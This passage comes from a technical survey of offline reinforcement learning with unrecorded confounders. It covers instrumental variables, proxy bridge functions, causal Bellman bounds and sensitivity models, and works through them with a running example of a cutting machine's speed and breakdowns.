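In the simplest case, where the data cover all d features evenly, Δ_H is about √log(1 + K/(n + d)). With d = 10 features and K = 1,000 online episodes, this is 2.1 with no logged episodes and 0.1 with n = 100,000 logged episodes. For a fixed K, Δ_H falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many logged episodes. Wang and colleagues give the same rate when n grows as K², but their formula then gives the slower rate n^(−1/4).

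The theorem gives an upper bound with unspecified constants, so it does not predict how much a log would help in practice. It also relies on demanding assumptions: the linear structure must be exact, and the learner must know either the adjusted features or the distribution of z in each state. If z is recorded, the learner could estimate that distribution from the log, but the theorem does not account for the resulting error.

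A second version, DOVI⁺, uses front-door adjustment when the log does not record the confounders. It runs one regression for each half-step and has a similar bound. The assumption about features is much harder to satisfy here, because the features are averages over an unrecorded variable.

Both versions also need a correct causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that experts can judge a graph more easily than a blanket assumption of no hidden confounding, which they call "opaque and not testable in practice". But expert judgment does not test the graph. Even if the log includes the material, the data cannot rule out another hidden variable that influenced the operator.

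### Later work without linearity

Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper reports no experiments. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, argue that its linear structure rarely holds in the real world and that its assumptions about features make the algorithms hard to implement. They drop both and apply the adjustment to the training data instead. In the front-door case, each logged step receives the weight

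Σ_a' P(a' | s) P(s', r | s, a', m) / P(s', r | s, a, m)

When the faulty controller's dial was at fast and the machine actually ran fast, a step the machine survived has weight 0.60/0.84 = 0.71, and a step on which it broke has weight 0.40/0.16 = 2.5. The learner gives less weight to survivals, which soft material made too common in the log, and more to breakdowns. The weights depend only on the log, so they stay the same as the policy improves. They work with any method whose training error depends only on s, a, r and s', including DQN and several other standard algorithms. A variant draws steps from the log with probabilities proportional to the weights.

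Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a person tries to swing upright. The person's emotions influence both the actions and the reward but are missing from the log. A controller sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one, and the log contains the action carried out, which serves as the intermediate variable. They tested conservative Q-learning, an offline method, under 16 combinations of confounding strength and other settings. In one combination, its average score was −98.5 without weights and 180.1 with them. When the person acted on negative emotions more often, the scores were −531.5 and 85.2.

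Weighting improved the score in all 16 combinations. Zhu and colleagues write that the resampling variant also did, but their table shows one exception (117.1 against 119.2). The tests favour the method because the simulator is designed to satisfy the front-door conditions. Estimating the weights becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

This work relaxes DOVI's linearity assumption but does not test DOVI's regret bound, because the agents learn only from logged data and do not explore. Zhu and colleagues still assume that the causal graph is known.

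## Can instruments or proxies make up for a missing variable?

Back-door and front-door adjustment each require particular variables, and many logs contain neither set. In those cases, an instrument or a proxy can sometimes help. An instrument affects the action but is unrelated to the hidden cause, and a proxy is a noisy measurement of the hidden cause.

### A slope from two supervisors

An instrument z is a recorded variable that shifts the logged action and affects the next state and reward only through that action. It must also share no hidden causes with the next state or reward.

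Take a cutting machine whose recorded state is the wear on its blade. Each step adds wear of 2a + u, where a is the speed and u is 3 for hard material and −3 for soft. The two materials are equally common, and the log omits them. The operator runs soft material faster. Two supervisors alternate by rota, and one of them always asks for more speed. The log then contains four equally common kinds of step:

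| Supervisor | Material (not in the log) | Speed | Added wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Soft | 7 | 11 |
| Hurried | Hard | 5 | 13 |
| Relaxed | Soft | 5 | 7 |
| Relaxed | Hard | 3 | 9 |

A straight line fitted to speed and wear has a slope of 0.5, although each unit of speed adds 2 units of wear. Comparing the supervisors gives the correct slope. Speed averages 6 and wear averages 12 under the hurried supervisor, while speed averages 4 and wear averages 8 under the relaxed one, so the slope is (12 − 8)/(6 − 4) = 2. This works because both supervisors get the same mix of materials. In general, the slope is the covariance of z with the next state divided by the covariance of z with the action.

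Using the supervisor as a back-door variable would make the estimate worse, because holding the supervisor fixed removes the only variation in speed that is unrelated to the material. Under either supervisor, wear falls by 2 when speed rises by 2, a slope of −1.

This error can lead a planner to choose the wrong speed. Suppose each step earns 10 plus the speed, and each unit of wear subtracts 1 from the total at the end of a ten-step shift. The fitted line predicts a total of 60 for always running at speed 7 and 40 for always running at speed 3, but the true totals are 30 and 70.

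### Instrumental variable value iteration

Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to nonlinear dynamics and many steps. They assume that

s' = F(s, a) + e,

where F is unknown and e is Gaussian noise with a known variance, drawn afresh at every step. The noise also influenced the logged action, so regressing s' on s and a does not recover F. But e is unrelated to the instrument and averages zero, so it disappears when one averages over all steps with the same z:

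E[s' | z] = E[F(s, a) | z]

The algorithm first looks for a function f that satisfies this equation, by solving

min_f max_g E[(f(s, a) − s') g(z)] − ½ E[g(z)²]

For a given f, the best g(z) is the average error of f among steps with that z. The maximum is therefore zero exactly when no value of the instrument predicts an error. The algorithm then runs value iteration backwards from the last step, with the estimate of F in place of the true function and fresh noise that no longer influences the action:

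Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(F(s, a) + e)]

This is the interventional Bellman equation, with T_do a Gaussian distribution centred on F(s, a). Liao and colleagues take the reward function as known.

Under the additive-noise assumption, the hidden variable shifts the next state by the same amount whatever the action. The cutting machine satisfies this, except that its noise is not Gaussian. The machine from the earlier sections violates it, because soft material raises the survival rate by 0.6 at high speed but has no effect at low speed.

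Weak instruments are the other difficulty. With 400 logged steps, the supervisors' slope of 2 has a standard error of about 0.15. If the supervisors shifted the speed by a tenth as much, the standard error would be roughly 1.5. Liao and colleagues' bound on the amount of data needed grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the instrument's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by 16.

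The motivating example is the choice of hospital for premature babies, with about 180,000 records of mothers from Pennsylvania. The instrument is the extra travel time to a hospital with a high-level intensive care unit, compared with one without. Travel time plausibly affects the choice of hospital, but it would not be a valid instrument if families near hospitals with these units were also healthier for reasons missing from the records.

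### A Bellman equation weighted by the instrument

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, do without additive noise. They restrict how the behaviour policy responds to the instrument instead. The instrument must have as many values as there are actions, so one can think of it as a recommendation. With two actions, define the compliance

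Δ(s, a) = P(a | s, z = a) − P(a | s, z ≠ a),

which is how much recommending a raises the probability of a. The key assumption is that this difference is the same for every value of the hidden variable. Then

T_do(s' | s, a) = [P(a, s' | s, z = a) − P(a, s' | s, z ≠ a)] / Δ(s, a)

This follows from writing each probability in the numerator as an average over u. The recommendation is unrelated to u, so each value of u contributes P(u | s) P(s' | s, a, u) times the compliance at that value. If the compliance is Δ(s, a) for every u, it cancels with the denominator.

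Suppose the first machine's operator receives a random recommendation at each step. On soft material, the operator runs fast with probability 1.0 if the recommendation is "fast" and 0.8 if it is "slow". On hard material, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0. Averaged over recommendations, the operator runs fast with probability 0.9 on soft material and 0.1 on hard, as the old operator did, so the logged survival rate at high speed is still 0.84. The machine runs fast and survives on 48 per cent of the steps where the recommendation is "fast" and 36 per cent of those where it is "slow". The compliance is 0.2, so the formula gives (0.48 − 0.36)/0.2 = 0.60, which is the interventional probability.

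Fu and colleagues put the same correction into the Bellman equation as a weight:

V^π(s) = E[ω (r + γ V^π(s')) | s], with ω = ± π(a | s) / (Δ(s, a) P(z | s))

The expectation is over the logged data, and the sign is positive when the action matches the recommendation and negative otherwise. For the policy that always runs fast, the weights on fast steps are 10 and −10. The usual weight without confounding, π(a | s) divided by the logged probability of a, would be 2. The large weights of opposite sign make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 steps, the estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.03 when the log contained the material.

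The compliance assumption matters as much as the instrument. If the operator followed recommendations only on soft material, the recommendation would change the action only on those steps, and the formula would give their survival rate, 0.9. A learner therefore has to assume either that the hidden variable does not change the effect of the action, as in the additive model, or that it does not change the response to the instrument.

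The weighted recursion also requires the confounder to be memoryless. For confounders that persist over time, Fu and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights along the whole history, but it requires infinitely long histories.

### Two noisy traces

Now suppose that nobody makes recommendations and the operator judges the material by touch. The log contains two imperfect indicators of the material, a hardness gauge's reading w and the supplier's label v. For a given material, the gauge reading must be unrelated to the speed and the label. For a given material and speed, the label must be unrelated to survival.

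The gauge reads "soft" on 80 per cent of soft pieces and 20 per cent of hard ones, but the learner does not know this and so cannot simply correct for the gauge's errors. A bridge function h(w, a) gets around the problem. It assigns a number to each reading so that, for each material, the average over readings equals the survival rate:

Σ_w P(w | u) h(w, a) = P(working | u, a)

Nobody can solve this equation directly, because u is hidden. But averaging both sides over the materials that occur with a given label and speed gives an equation without u:

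Σ_w P(w | v, a) h(w, a) = P(working | v, a)

On fast steps, the log might show these frequencies:

| Supplier's label | Gauge reads "soft" | Machine survives |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hard | 0.62 | 0.72 |

This gives two equations with two unknowns:

0.77 h(soft) + 0.23 h(hard) = 0.87

0.62 h(soft) + 0.38 h(hard) = 0.72

The matrix of coefficients has determinant 0.77 × 0.38 − 0.23 × 0.62 = 0.15. Inverting it gives

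h(soft) = (0.38 × 0.87 − 0.23 × 0.72)/0.15 = 1.1

h(hard) = (0.77 × 0.72 − 0.62 × 0.87)/0.15 = 0.1

A bridge function's values need not be probabilities, so it can take the value 1.1. The gauge reads "soft" on half of all steps, counting both fast and slow ones. Averaging the bridge function over the gauge's readings gives the interventional probability, 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.60.

The calculation extends a straight line. As the share of "soft" readings falls from 0.77 to 0.62, survival falls from 0.87 to 0.72. An agent that always ran fast would see a share of 0.50, where the line gives a survival of 0.60.

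Extending a line through two known points can greatly magnify errors when the points are close together. Suppose the label is only weakly related to the material, so that the shares are 0.746 and 0.716, the survival rates are 0.846 and 0.816, and the determinant is 0.03. With exact figures the answer is still 0.60, but if the learner overestimates the lower survival rate by 0.01, the result is 0.68. The same error with the better label gives 0.62. If the label were unrelated to the material, the determinant would be zero and the equations would have no unique solution.

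With more kinds of material, each trace must have at least as many values as there are kinds. For memoryless confounders, the learner can solve one such system for each next state and one for the reward, then put the results into the interventional Bellman equation.

### When the hidden state carries over

In a partially observable process, the agent receives an observation that depends on a hidden state. The problem is confounded if the behaviour policy responded to the hidden state while the target policy can use only the observation. Because the hidden state carries over from one step to the next, the previous and current observations can serve as two proxies for it.

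Tennenholtz and colleagues use this in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019). Their method covers processes with finitely many states and observations. Let a capital O stand for all possible observations at a step, so that P(O_k | O_{k−1}, a_k) is a matrix. The probability of a reward r_t under the target policy is a sum over all observed histories of

[Π_k π(a_k | o_k)] P(r_t, o_t | O_{t−1}, a_t) W_t ⋯ W_1 W_0

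where for k of at least 1

W_k = P(O_k | O_{k−1}, a_k)⁻¹ P(O_k, o_{k−1} | O_{k−2}, a_{k−1})

The first weight matrix W_0 uses an extra observation from before the start. Every other factor comes from the log or the target policy. Each step now needs its own inverse, which serves the same purpose as the two-by-two inversion above, so errors from nearly singular matrices multiply. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method only in a small tabular environment and suggest better sampling techniques to reduce the variance.

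Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, use bridge functions instead of matrices, which also allows continuous observations. Bennett and Kallus take a similar approach in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*. Let o⁻ be the previous observation and o' the next one. The equation that replaces the Bellman equation is

E[b(a, o) | a, o⁻] = E[π(a | o) (r + γ Σ_a' b(a', o')) | a, o⁻]

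The policy's value is the average of Σ_a b(a, o) over first observations. The equation has the form of a reward plus discounted future value, but it holds only on average given the previous observation, so b(a, o) is not the value of seeing o. The learner obtains the policy's value averaged over the possible hidden starting states.

For finite processes, the required bridge functions exist if the matrix P(O | O⁻, a) has rank equal to the number of hidden states. This rank condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The solution b need not be unique, but Shi, Uehara and colleagues prove for the one-step case that any solution gives the correct value if a second bridge function, for the behaviour policy's action probabilities, also exists.

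The paper illustrates the bias with two hidden states, two observations and two actions, using 10,000 histories of 100 steps. When the behaviour policy chose the action matching the hidden state 75 per cent of the time, the target policy's true value was 4.94. The paper's method gave an estimate of 5.01, while a standard method that treated the observation as the state gave 7.0. When the behaviour policy matched the state only 25 per cent of the time, the true value was 5.03, and the paper's method gave 5.07 while the standard method gave 3.01.

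### A corrected reward with an uncorrected transition

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, want to combine proxies with ordinary planning. In their setting, a hidden context influences the logged action, the reward and the next state. They calculate the reward term of the Bellman equation with weight matrices like those of Tennenholtz and colleagues. For the future value they use a transition averaged over the behaviour policy, which in the present notation is

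Σ_u P(s' | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

This average is T_obs, because its weights are P(u | s, a) and not P(u | s). The log does determine it, as the paper claims, but it describes what followed the expert's actions. On the machine that keeps one piece of material, T_obs for the first fast step is 0.84, while T_do is 0.60. Correcting the reward would not help there, because a working machine earns 1 on any material. The paper's Bellman equation is therefore interventional only in its reward term, unless T_obs and T_do agree.

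Evaluating a policy does not require this mixture, because the weight-matrix formula gives the expected reward at every step under the target policy, and the sum of these expected rewards is the policy's value.

The formula requires an invertible matrix that relates the previous observation to the full hidden state, which in this setting is the pair of recorded state and context. The paper's simulation of intensive care has four severity levels and two risk profiles, so there are eight pairs but only four observations, and an eight-by-four matrix has no inverse. The same problem arises whenever the context has two or more values and the observation is just the recorded state.

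In the simulation, the learned policy's expected return, estimated from 1,000 episodes, was about 1.4 per cent higher than that of a model fitted directly to the log. The fitting procedure also gave more accurate predictions of patients' states from the second hour on. The procedure can therefore help in one example, but that example violates the theorem's assumption, so the results do not support the theorem.

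### Combining several environments

An agent may also act in an environment that differs from those in the logs. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine two logs, neither of which would be enough alone. Their example is controlling an influenza strain in one region using data on the same strain elsewhere and on related strains in that region.

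The method relies on a recorded variable c that affects the reward and next state but is unrelated to the action and the hidden confounder, given the state. The first source must respond to s, a and c as the new environment does. The second must have the same distribution of c in each state. Then

T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_c P₁(s' | s, c, do(a)) P₂(c | s)

where the subscripts denote the two sources. Suppose a company is opening a new plant. At its old plant, the same type of machine survives a fast step with probability 0.7 in dry air and 0.4 in humid air. Another factory near the new site has different machines, but its log shows that the air there is humid on 80 per cent of steps. The new plant's survival rate at high speed is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

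The first source is confounded, so Liao, Ren and Yang use an instrument to estimate its average reward and average next state, assuming additive noise as in the 2021 paper. A Bellman equation requires the whole distribution of the next state, so they also assume that this distribution is Gaussian with a known variance. They let the hidden variable depend on its own previous value, but their Bellman equations use only the recorded state. Such a recursion can fail when the confounder has memory, as in the example of the machine with lasting material.

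They tested the approach in a simulated process with four states, four actions and five steps. The learned policy's shortfall from the best possible value fell from 0.119 with 1,000 histories per source to 0.005 with 32,000. The alternatives stopped improving:

| Method | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|
| Both sources, no instrument | about 0.055 |
| First source only, with instrument | 0.02 to 0.04 |
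| Pooled data, no causal adjustment | about 0.44 |

In a one-step version, using the instrument only in the second source gave larger errors than pooling the data without adjustment (0.37 versus 0.31), because the second source had the wrong reward mechanism. The simulations satisfy the causal assumptions by design, so they show that each component matters when those assumptions hold. The sequential test used finite states and planned with point estimates, whereas the theoretical guarantee covers Gaussian dynamics and an algorithm that plans for the worst plausible model.

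### Which assumptions can data test?

We can check from the log that the instrument changes the action, by comparing the supervisors' average speeds, and that the two proxies are related, by using the logged frequencies to compute the determinant of 0.15. But we cannot tell from the log how many kinds of material there are. If there were a third kind, the two-by-two matrix could still be invertible and the answer could be wrong.

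The requirement that an instrument affect the next state only through the action is much harder to test. Suppose the hurried supervisor also skimps on lubrication, which adds 1 unit of wear per step. The difference in average wear becomes 5, and the estimated slope becomes 2.5. The wear left over after subtracting 2.5 times the speed has the same distribution under both supervisors, so the mistake can't be detected from the log.

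Additional instruments or proxy values make it possible to check some of the assumptions. A third supervisor would give a second estimate of the slope, and if the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption must be false. If they agreed, both could still have the same bias. An estimated probability below 0 or above 1 is also a warning, but an estimate can look plausible even when an assumption fails, as the 0.9 did for the operator who followed recommendations only on soft material.

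A test of the Markov property can detect some persistent confounders. When sources are combined, a learner can compare the distribution of c with records from the new environment, if any exist. To check that the environment responds to actions in the same way, someone has to act in it.

A small experiment, such as a hundred fast steps on new machines, can test the final estimate without testing each assumption separately. If no experiment is possible and the assumptions are not credible, the learner may only be able to bound the value.

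## What can be said about values when the effect of an action cannot be determined?

For the machine that receives new material at every step, the survival rate was 0.84 on the half of steps that the operator ran fast. The log does not contain the rate that high speed would have achieved on the other half, but that rate must lie between 0 and 1. The overall rate for an agent that always chooses high speed is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.42 and at most 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92. The same reasoning gives 0.40 to 0.90 for low speed. The true rates, 0.60 and 0.80 respectively, fall within these intervals. The learner can compute the intervals without an instrument, a proxy or a record of the material.

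### The causal Bellman bounds

Bareinboim and colleagues trace such limits for a single decision to work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990. Zhang and Bareinboim extended them to Markov decision processes with memoryless confounders. Let P(a | s) be how often the logged action in state s was a. Then

P(a | s) T_obs(s' | s, a) ≤ T_do(s' | s, a) ≤ P(a | s) T_obs(s' | s, a) + 1 − P(a | s)

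The same holds for the average reward, except that the unknown part lies between the smallest and largest possible rewards, r_min and r_max.

The lowest value compatible with these limits comes from choosing the worst permitted reward and transition in every state. The log fixes the share P(a | s) of the outcomes. The remaining share can go to any state, so the worst case sends all of it to the state with the lowest value. This gives

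Q_low^π(s, a) = P(a | s) [ r_obs(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_obs(s' | s, a) V_low^π(s') ] + (1 − P(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_s' V_low^π(s') ]

V_low^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_low^π(s, a)

The upper limits use r_max instead of r_min and a maximum over states instead of a minimum. The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman equation with logged probabilities, weighted by the share of logged steps that take the action in question. If the behaviour policy never took that action, the first bracket has zero weight and the limits remain valid, so the method does not need overlap.

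The contraction argument for the ordinary Bellman equation works for minima as well as maxima, so each recursion has one solution and repeated substitution converges to it.

Zhang and Bareinboim treat only the evaluation of a given policy, but the extension to the best policy is short. A maximum replaces the average over the target policy's actions:

Q*_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [ r_obs(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_obs(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*_low(s', a') ] + (1 − P(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_s' max_a' Q*_low(s', a') ]

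The solution is the highest value that any policy can guarantee, so the true Q* cannot be lower. The corresponding recursion with r_max and the maximum over states gives an upper bound on Q*.

Zhang and Bareinboim call their bounds sharp, which means that the log and the Markov property alone are not enough to narrow them. For each end of the interval, some process would produce the same log and have that value. Sharp intervals can still be wide. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues point out in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (2024) that the interval for a transition probability has width 1 − P(a | s) in any environment. With K actions, these widths add up to K − 1, so they cannot all be small. If the behaviour policy took the target policy's action half the time in every state, and nothing else is known, the interval for the value covers at least half of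 the conceivable range.

### Why the higher lower limit can belong to the worse action

Suppose the learner knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a broken machine is worth 0. For always running slowly, the recursions become

V_low = 0.5 (1 + 0.9 × 0.80 V_low) + 0.5 × 0

V_high = 0.5 (1 + 0.9 × 0.80 V_high) + 0.5 (1 + 0.9 V_high)

The solutions for both policies are:

| | Always fast | Always slow |
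|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| True value | 2.17 | 3.57 |
| Upper limit | 5.81 | 5.26 |

The upper limit on the value of always running slowly depends heavily on knowing that a broken machine stays broken. Suppose the learner did not know this, and the operator kept choosing a speed for broken machines, picking each speed half the time. The learner could not then use the log to rule out that the other speed would have revived them, and the upper limit would rise to 9.30.

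Both intervals contain the true values, but a cautious learner that picks the policy with the highest lower limit will wrongly run the machine fast. For an action that the operator took on a share q of the steps, the lower limit is q/(1 − 0.9 q T_obs), which rises with q and with the logged survival rate T_obs. Since q is the same for both speeds, the comparison depends only on the logged survival rates, which confounding had distorted in favour of high speed.

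The dependence on q can even make the lower limit higher for the worse action. Suppose an impatient operator runs the machine fast on all soft material and on 80 per cent of hard material. In this log, the survival rate is 0.63 at high speed and 0.80 at low speed, so a learner who ignored confounding altogether would correctly run the machine slowly. But 90 per cent of the steps are fast, and the interval is 1.85 to 2.52 for always running fast and 0.11 to 8.47 for always running slowly. The lower limit is higher for high speed only because the log contains so many fast steps.

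Causal Bellman bounds from a single log can never prove that one action is better than another in the same state. Take a single decision with rewards from 0 to 1. The lower limit for action a is at most P(a | s), which it reaches if every logged use of a earned a reward of 1. The upper limit for another action b is at least 1 − P(b | s), because the steps without b might all have earned 1 under b. Since P(a | s) and P(b | s) add up to at most 1, the lower limit for a cannot exceed the upper limit for b. The same argument works for Q-values. To rank actions, a learner needs further assumptions, another log or an experiment.

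### Learning the bounds from logged steps

One can compute the bounds by first estimating P(a | s), T_obs and r_obs. Zhang and Bareinboim also give two algorithms that skip this model and update the limits one logged step at a time. The first, causal temporal-difference learning, relies on a rearranged version of the recursion for V:

V_low^π(s) = Σ_a P(a | s) { π(a | s) [ r_obs(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_obs(s' | s, a) V_low^π(s') ] + (1 − π(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_s' V_low^π(s') ] }

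The two versions agree because both give the worst case a total weight of 1 − Σ_a π(a | s) P(a | s). Here, however, the outer average runs over the logged actions, so every logged step is a random sample from it. (Some lines of the published proof print the upper reward limit instead of the lower one and omit γ, but the result is unaffected.)

The algorithm computes an error after each logged step:

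δ = π(a | s) [r + γ V(s')] + (1 − π(a | s)) [r_min + γ min V] − V(s)

It then moves V(s) by a small multiple of δ. When it evaluates the always-slow policy on the machine, a logged slow step moves the estimate for "working" towards 1 + 0.9 V(s'), and a logged fast step moves it towards 0, whatever happened on that step. Unlike many standard off-policy methods, this method does not divide by the behaviour policy's probability of the logged action, because how that probability depended on the hidden variable cannot be determined from the log.

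The algorithm also updates states visited earlier in the episode, using eligibility traces that record how recently each state occurred. At every step, it multiplies the traces by λγπ(a | s), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. An error therefore affects an earlier state only to the extent that the target policy would have taken the actions logged since then.

The second algorithm, causal tree backup, uses the original recursion for Q and updates the estimates for all actions at once. It moves the estimate for the logged action towards r + γ Σ_a' π(a' | s') Q(s', a'), and the estimates for all other actions towards r_min plus the discounted value of the worst state. Both algorithms give upper bounds if r_max and the best state replace r_min and the worst state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both converge to the bounds with probability 1 under the usual conditions on step sizes.

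The test environment for the algorithms is a windy gridworld with nine cells. An agent starts at the top left and has to reach the middle of the bottom row. It can move in four directions or stay put, and each step gives a reward of −1. There is no wind on 60 per cent of steps. On the others, wind pushes the agent one cell north, south, east or west, with equal probability. The behaviour policy receives the wind as an input, but the log does not record it.

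In the top-left corner, the behaviour policy moves right when the wind blows north or south and down otherwise. An agent that always chose "down" there would land in the bottom-left corner on 10 per cent of its attempts, when a south wind carries it one cell further. This transition never follows "down" in the log, because the behaviour policy did not choose "down" in a south wind. The log contains "down" on 80 per cent of visits to the corner, so the interval for the transition is 0 to 0.2.

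With 50,000 logged steps, three standard methods gave values that deviated from the true ones, while both new algorithms recovered intervals that contained the true values. In a second test, the behaviour policy ignored the wind but always took the same action in a given cell, so many actions of the target policy never occurred in the log. In this test too, the standard methods were inaccurate and the intervals contained the true values. Since the theorem guarantees this outcome for a sufficiently long log, the experiment mainly confirms that the algorithms converge in practice. A grid of nine cells shows little about how useful the intervals would be in larger problems.

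### Limiting the influence of the hidden variable

The causal Bellman bounds allow for an operator whose choices depend completely on the hidden variable, which is often too pessimistic. A sensitivity model instead assumes a limit on this dependence, and the analyst then varies that limit.

The usual limit concerns odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. As before, β(a | s, u) is the behaviour policy's probability of a when the hidden variable is u. The assumption is that for some number Γ of at least 1,

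1/Γ ≤ [β(a | s, u) / (1 − β(a | s, u))] / [P(a | s) / (1 − P(a | s))] ≤ Γ

for every s, a and u. At Γ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the action. The machine's operator runs fast on half of all steps, so the overall odds are 1. On soft material the probability is 0.9 and the odds are 9, and on hard material they are 1/9, so the true Γ is 9.

To see how Γ limits a transition, start from Bayes' rule, which gives P(u | s) = P(u | s, a) P(a | s)/β(a | s, u). Substituting this into the formula for T_do shows that each logged step ought to count with the weight P(a | s)/β(a | s, u). Steps that the operator was unlikely to choose count for more. The weights are unknown, but the limit on the odds confines them to the range

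P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))/Γ ≤ weight ≤ P(a | s) + Γ (1 − P(a | s))

and their average over the logged steps with s and a must be 1. For the lower limit on the value, an imagined adversary gives the largest weight to the steps with the worst outcomes and the smallest weight to all others. Since the average is 1, the largest weight goes to exactly the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of the steps. Let y = r + γ V_low(s') and let w be the smallest permitted weight. Then

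Q_low(s, a) = w × (average of y) + (1 − w) × (average of y over the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of steps)

The second average is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), and Rawat describes the whole expression as a Bellman operator with a CVaR penalty. As Γ grows without limit, w falls to P(a | s) and the second average approaches the worst outcome in the log. If the log contains the worst possible outcomes, the equation then becomes the causal Bellman bound.

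On the machine, a working step always earns 1. If the learner uses this fact, the intervals are:

| Γ | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 3.57 |
| 1.25 | 3.82 to 4.36 | 3.31 to 3.82 |
| 2 | 3.16 to 4.81 | 2.70 to 4.26 |
| 4 | 2.17 to 5.26 | 1.82 to 4.71 |
| 9 | 1.72 to 5.56 | 1.67 to 5.00 |
| No limit | 1.61 to 5.81 | 1.56 to 5.26 |

We could prove from the log that running fast is better if Γ were at most 1.25, but above that the intervals overlap. An operator who ran fast on 56 per cent of soft steps and 44 per cent of hard ones would have a Γ of 1.25, so a slight preference of this kind is enough to undermine the conclusion. This threshold is the most useful result of the analysis, and finding it does not require knowing the true Γ.

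The lower limit is larger for high speed at every Γ, so choosing by the lower limit would be a mistake here. A sensitivity model makes the intervals narrower but does not correct the direction of the bias in the log.

### Robust decision processes

Planning against an adversary who picks the worst transition probabilities is older than its use for confounding. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that the probabilities belong to some set, and each step of value iteration includes a minimisation over that set. For a given policy, this is

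V_low(s) = min_{T ∈ G(s)} Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) V_low(s') ]

where G(s) contains the transition tables for state s that are compatible with what the planner knows.

The problem is easiest if the adversary can choose separately for every pair of state and action, as in the causal Bellman bounds. A limit on the odds links the choices for different actions in the same state, because the behaviour policy's probabilities must sum to 1 for each value of the hidden variable. Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, notes that the choices for different states remain separate, and that known methods solve such problems efficiently. Treating each action separately still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound can be lower than necessary.

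The robust formulation can also include knowledge about the environment. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, Δ, on how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of each next state from the logged odds. If the hidden variable cannot shift them at all, there is no bias, however strongly the operator reacted to it. On the machine, the true Δ is about 12, because the odds of surviving a fast step are 5.25 in the log but 0.43 on hard material.

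### Three approaches with different conclusions

Two 2020 papers reached very different conclusions about how informative such bounds can be. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) assume memoryless confounders and bound the long-run average reward of a process that never ends. They replace the Bellman recursion with an equation for the ratio of how often the target policy visits each state to how often the behaviour policy did. They prove that their interval is sharp. Checking whether given visit ratios are possible is a linear program, but finding the ones with the lowest value is a hard nonconvex problem, which they solve approximately by gradient descent. If the descent stops at a local minimum above the global one, the computed lower limit is too high and may exclude the true value.

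Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, did not assume that confounders are memoryless. They found that even slight confounding at every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so they derived bounds only for the case where the hidden variable influences a single decision.

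Bruns-Smith attributes the gap between these results to the memoryless assumption. To measure its effect, he computed lower limits on a target policy's value in four small test problems, with confounding only at the first step and Γ set to its true value:

| Problem | Value ignoring confounding | Bruns-Smith's limit | Namkoong and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
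| Graph | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | −15.69 | −15.96 | −64.50 |
| Gridworld | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

The comparison is not quite even, because Namkoong and colleagues limit the odds ratio between any two values of the hidden variable. This ratio grows roughly as Γ² and is 81 for the machine's operator. When Bruns-Smith used the same number for both methods, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds improved in the first two problems but remained useless in the other two. Their intervals are wider partly because their weaker assumption allows persistent confounders, which his method does not cover.

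In his main experiment, Bruns-Smith allowed confounding at every step and varied Γ and Δ from 1.1 to 10. Each problem had about 30,000 logged steps and a target policy that looked better than the behaviour policy when confounding was ignored. He measured how much confounding it took before the lower limit no longer guaranteed an improvement. With Γ alone and each action treated separately, the guarantee disappeared at Γ = 6 in the graph problem and below Γ = 3 in the other three. Under the robust formulation, the guarantee held for all tested values of Γ and Δ in the graph and mountain car problems. In the gridworld, it held for all tested values of Γ when Δ was 2.

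These results show how much an analyst can gain from knowing the environment, but they also assume that confounders are memoryless. Bruns-Smith warns that this assumption is unreasonable for many applications, especially in medicine, where a patient's unrecorded illness or income rarely changes between appointments. Kallus and Zhou listed such fixed traits among the confounders their method permits. But the method requires the ratio of state visits under the two policies to be the same for every value of the hidden variable, and a fixed trait generally violates this. Suppose the piece of material in the machine never changes, and someone repairs the machine in the step after each breakdown. If the machine always ran slowly, it would be working 83 per cent of the time on either material. If a coin toss set the speed, it would be working 87 per cent of the time on soft material and 69 per cent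 on hard, so the ratio differs between materials.

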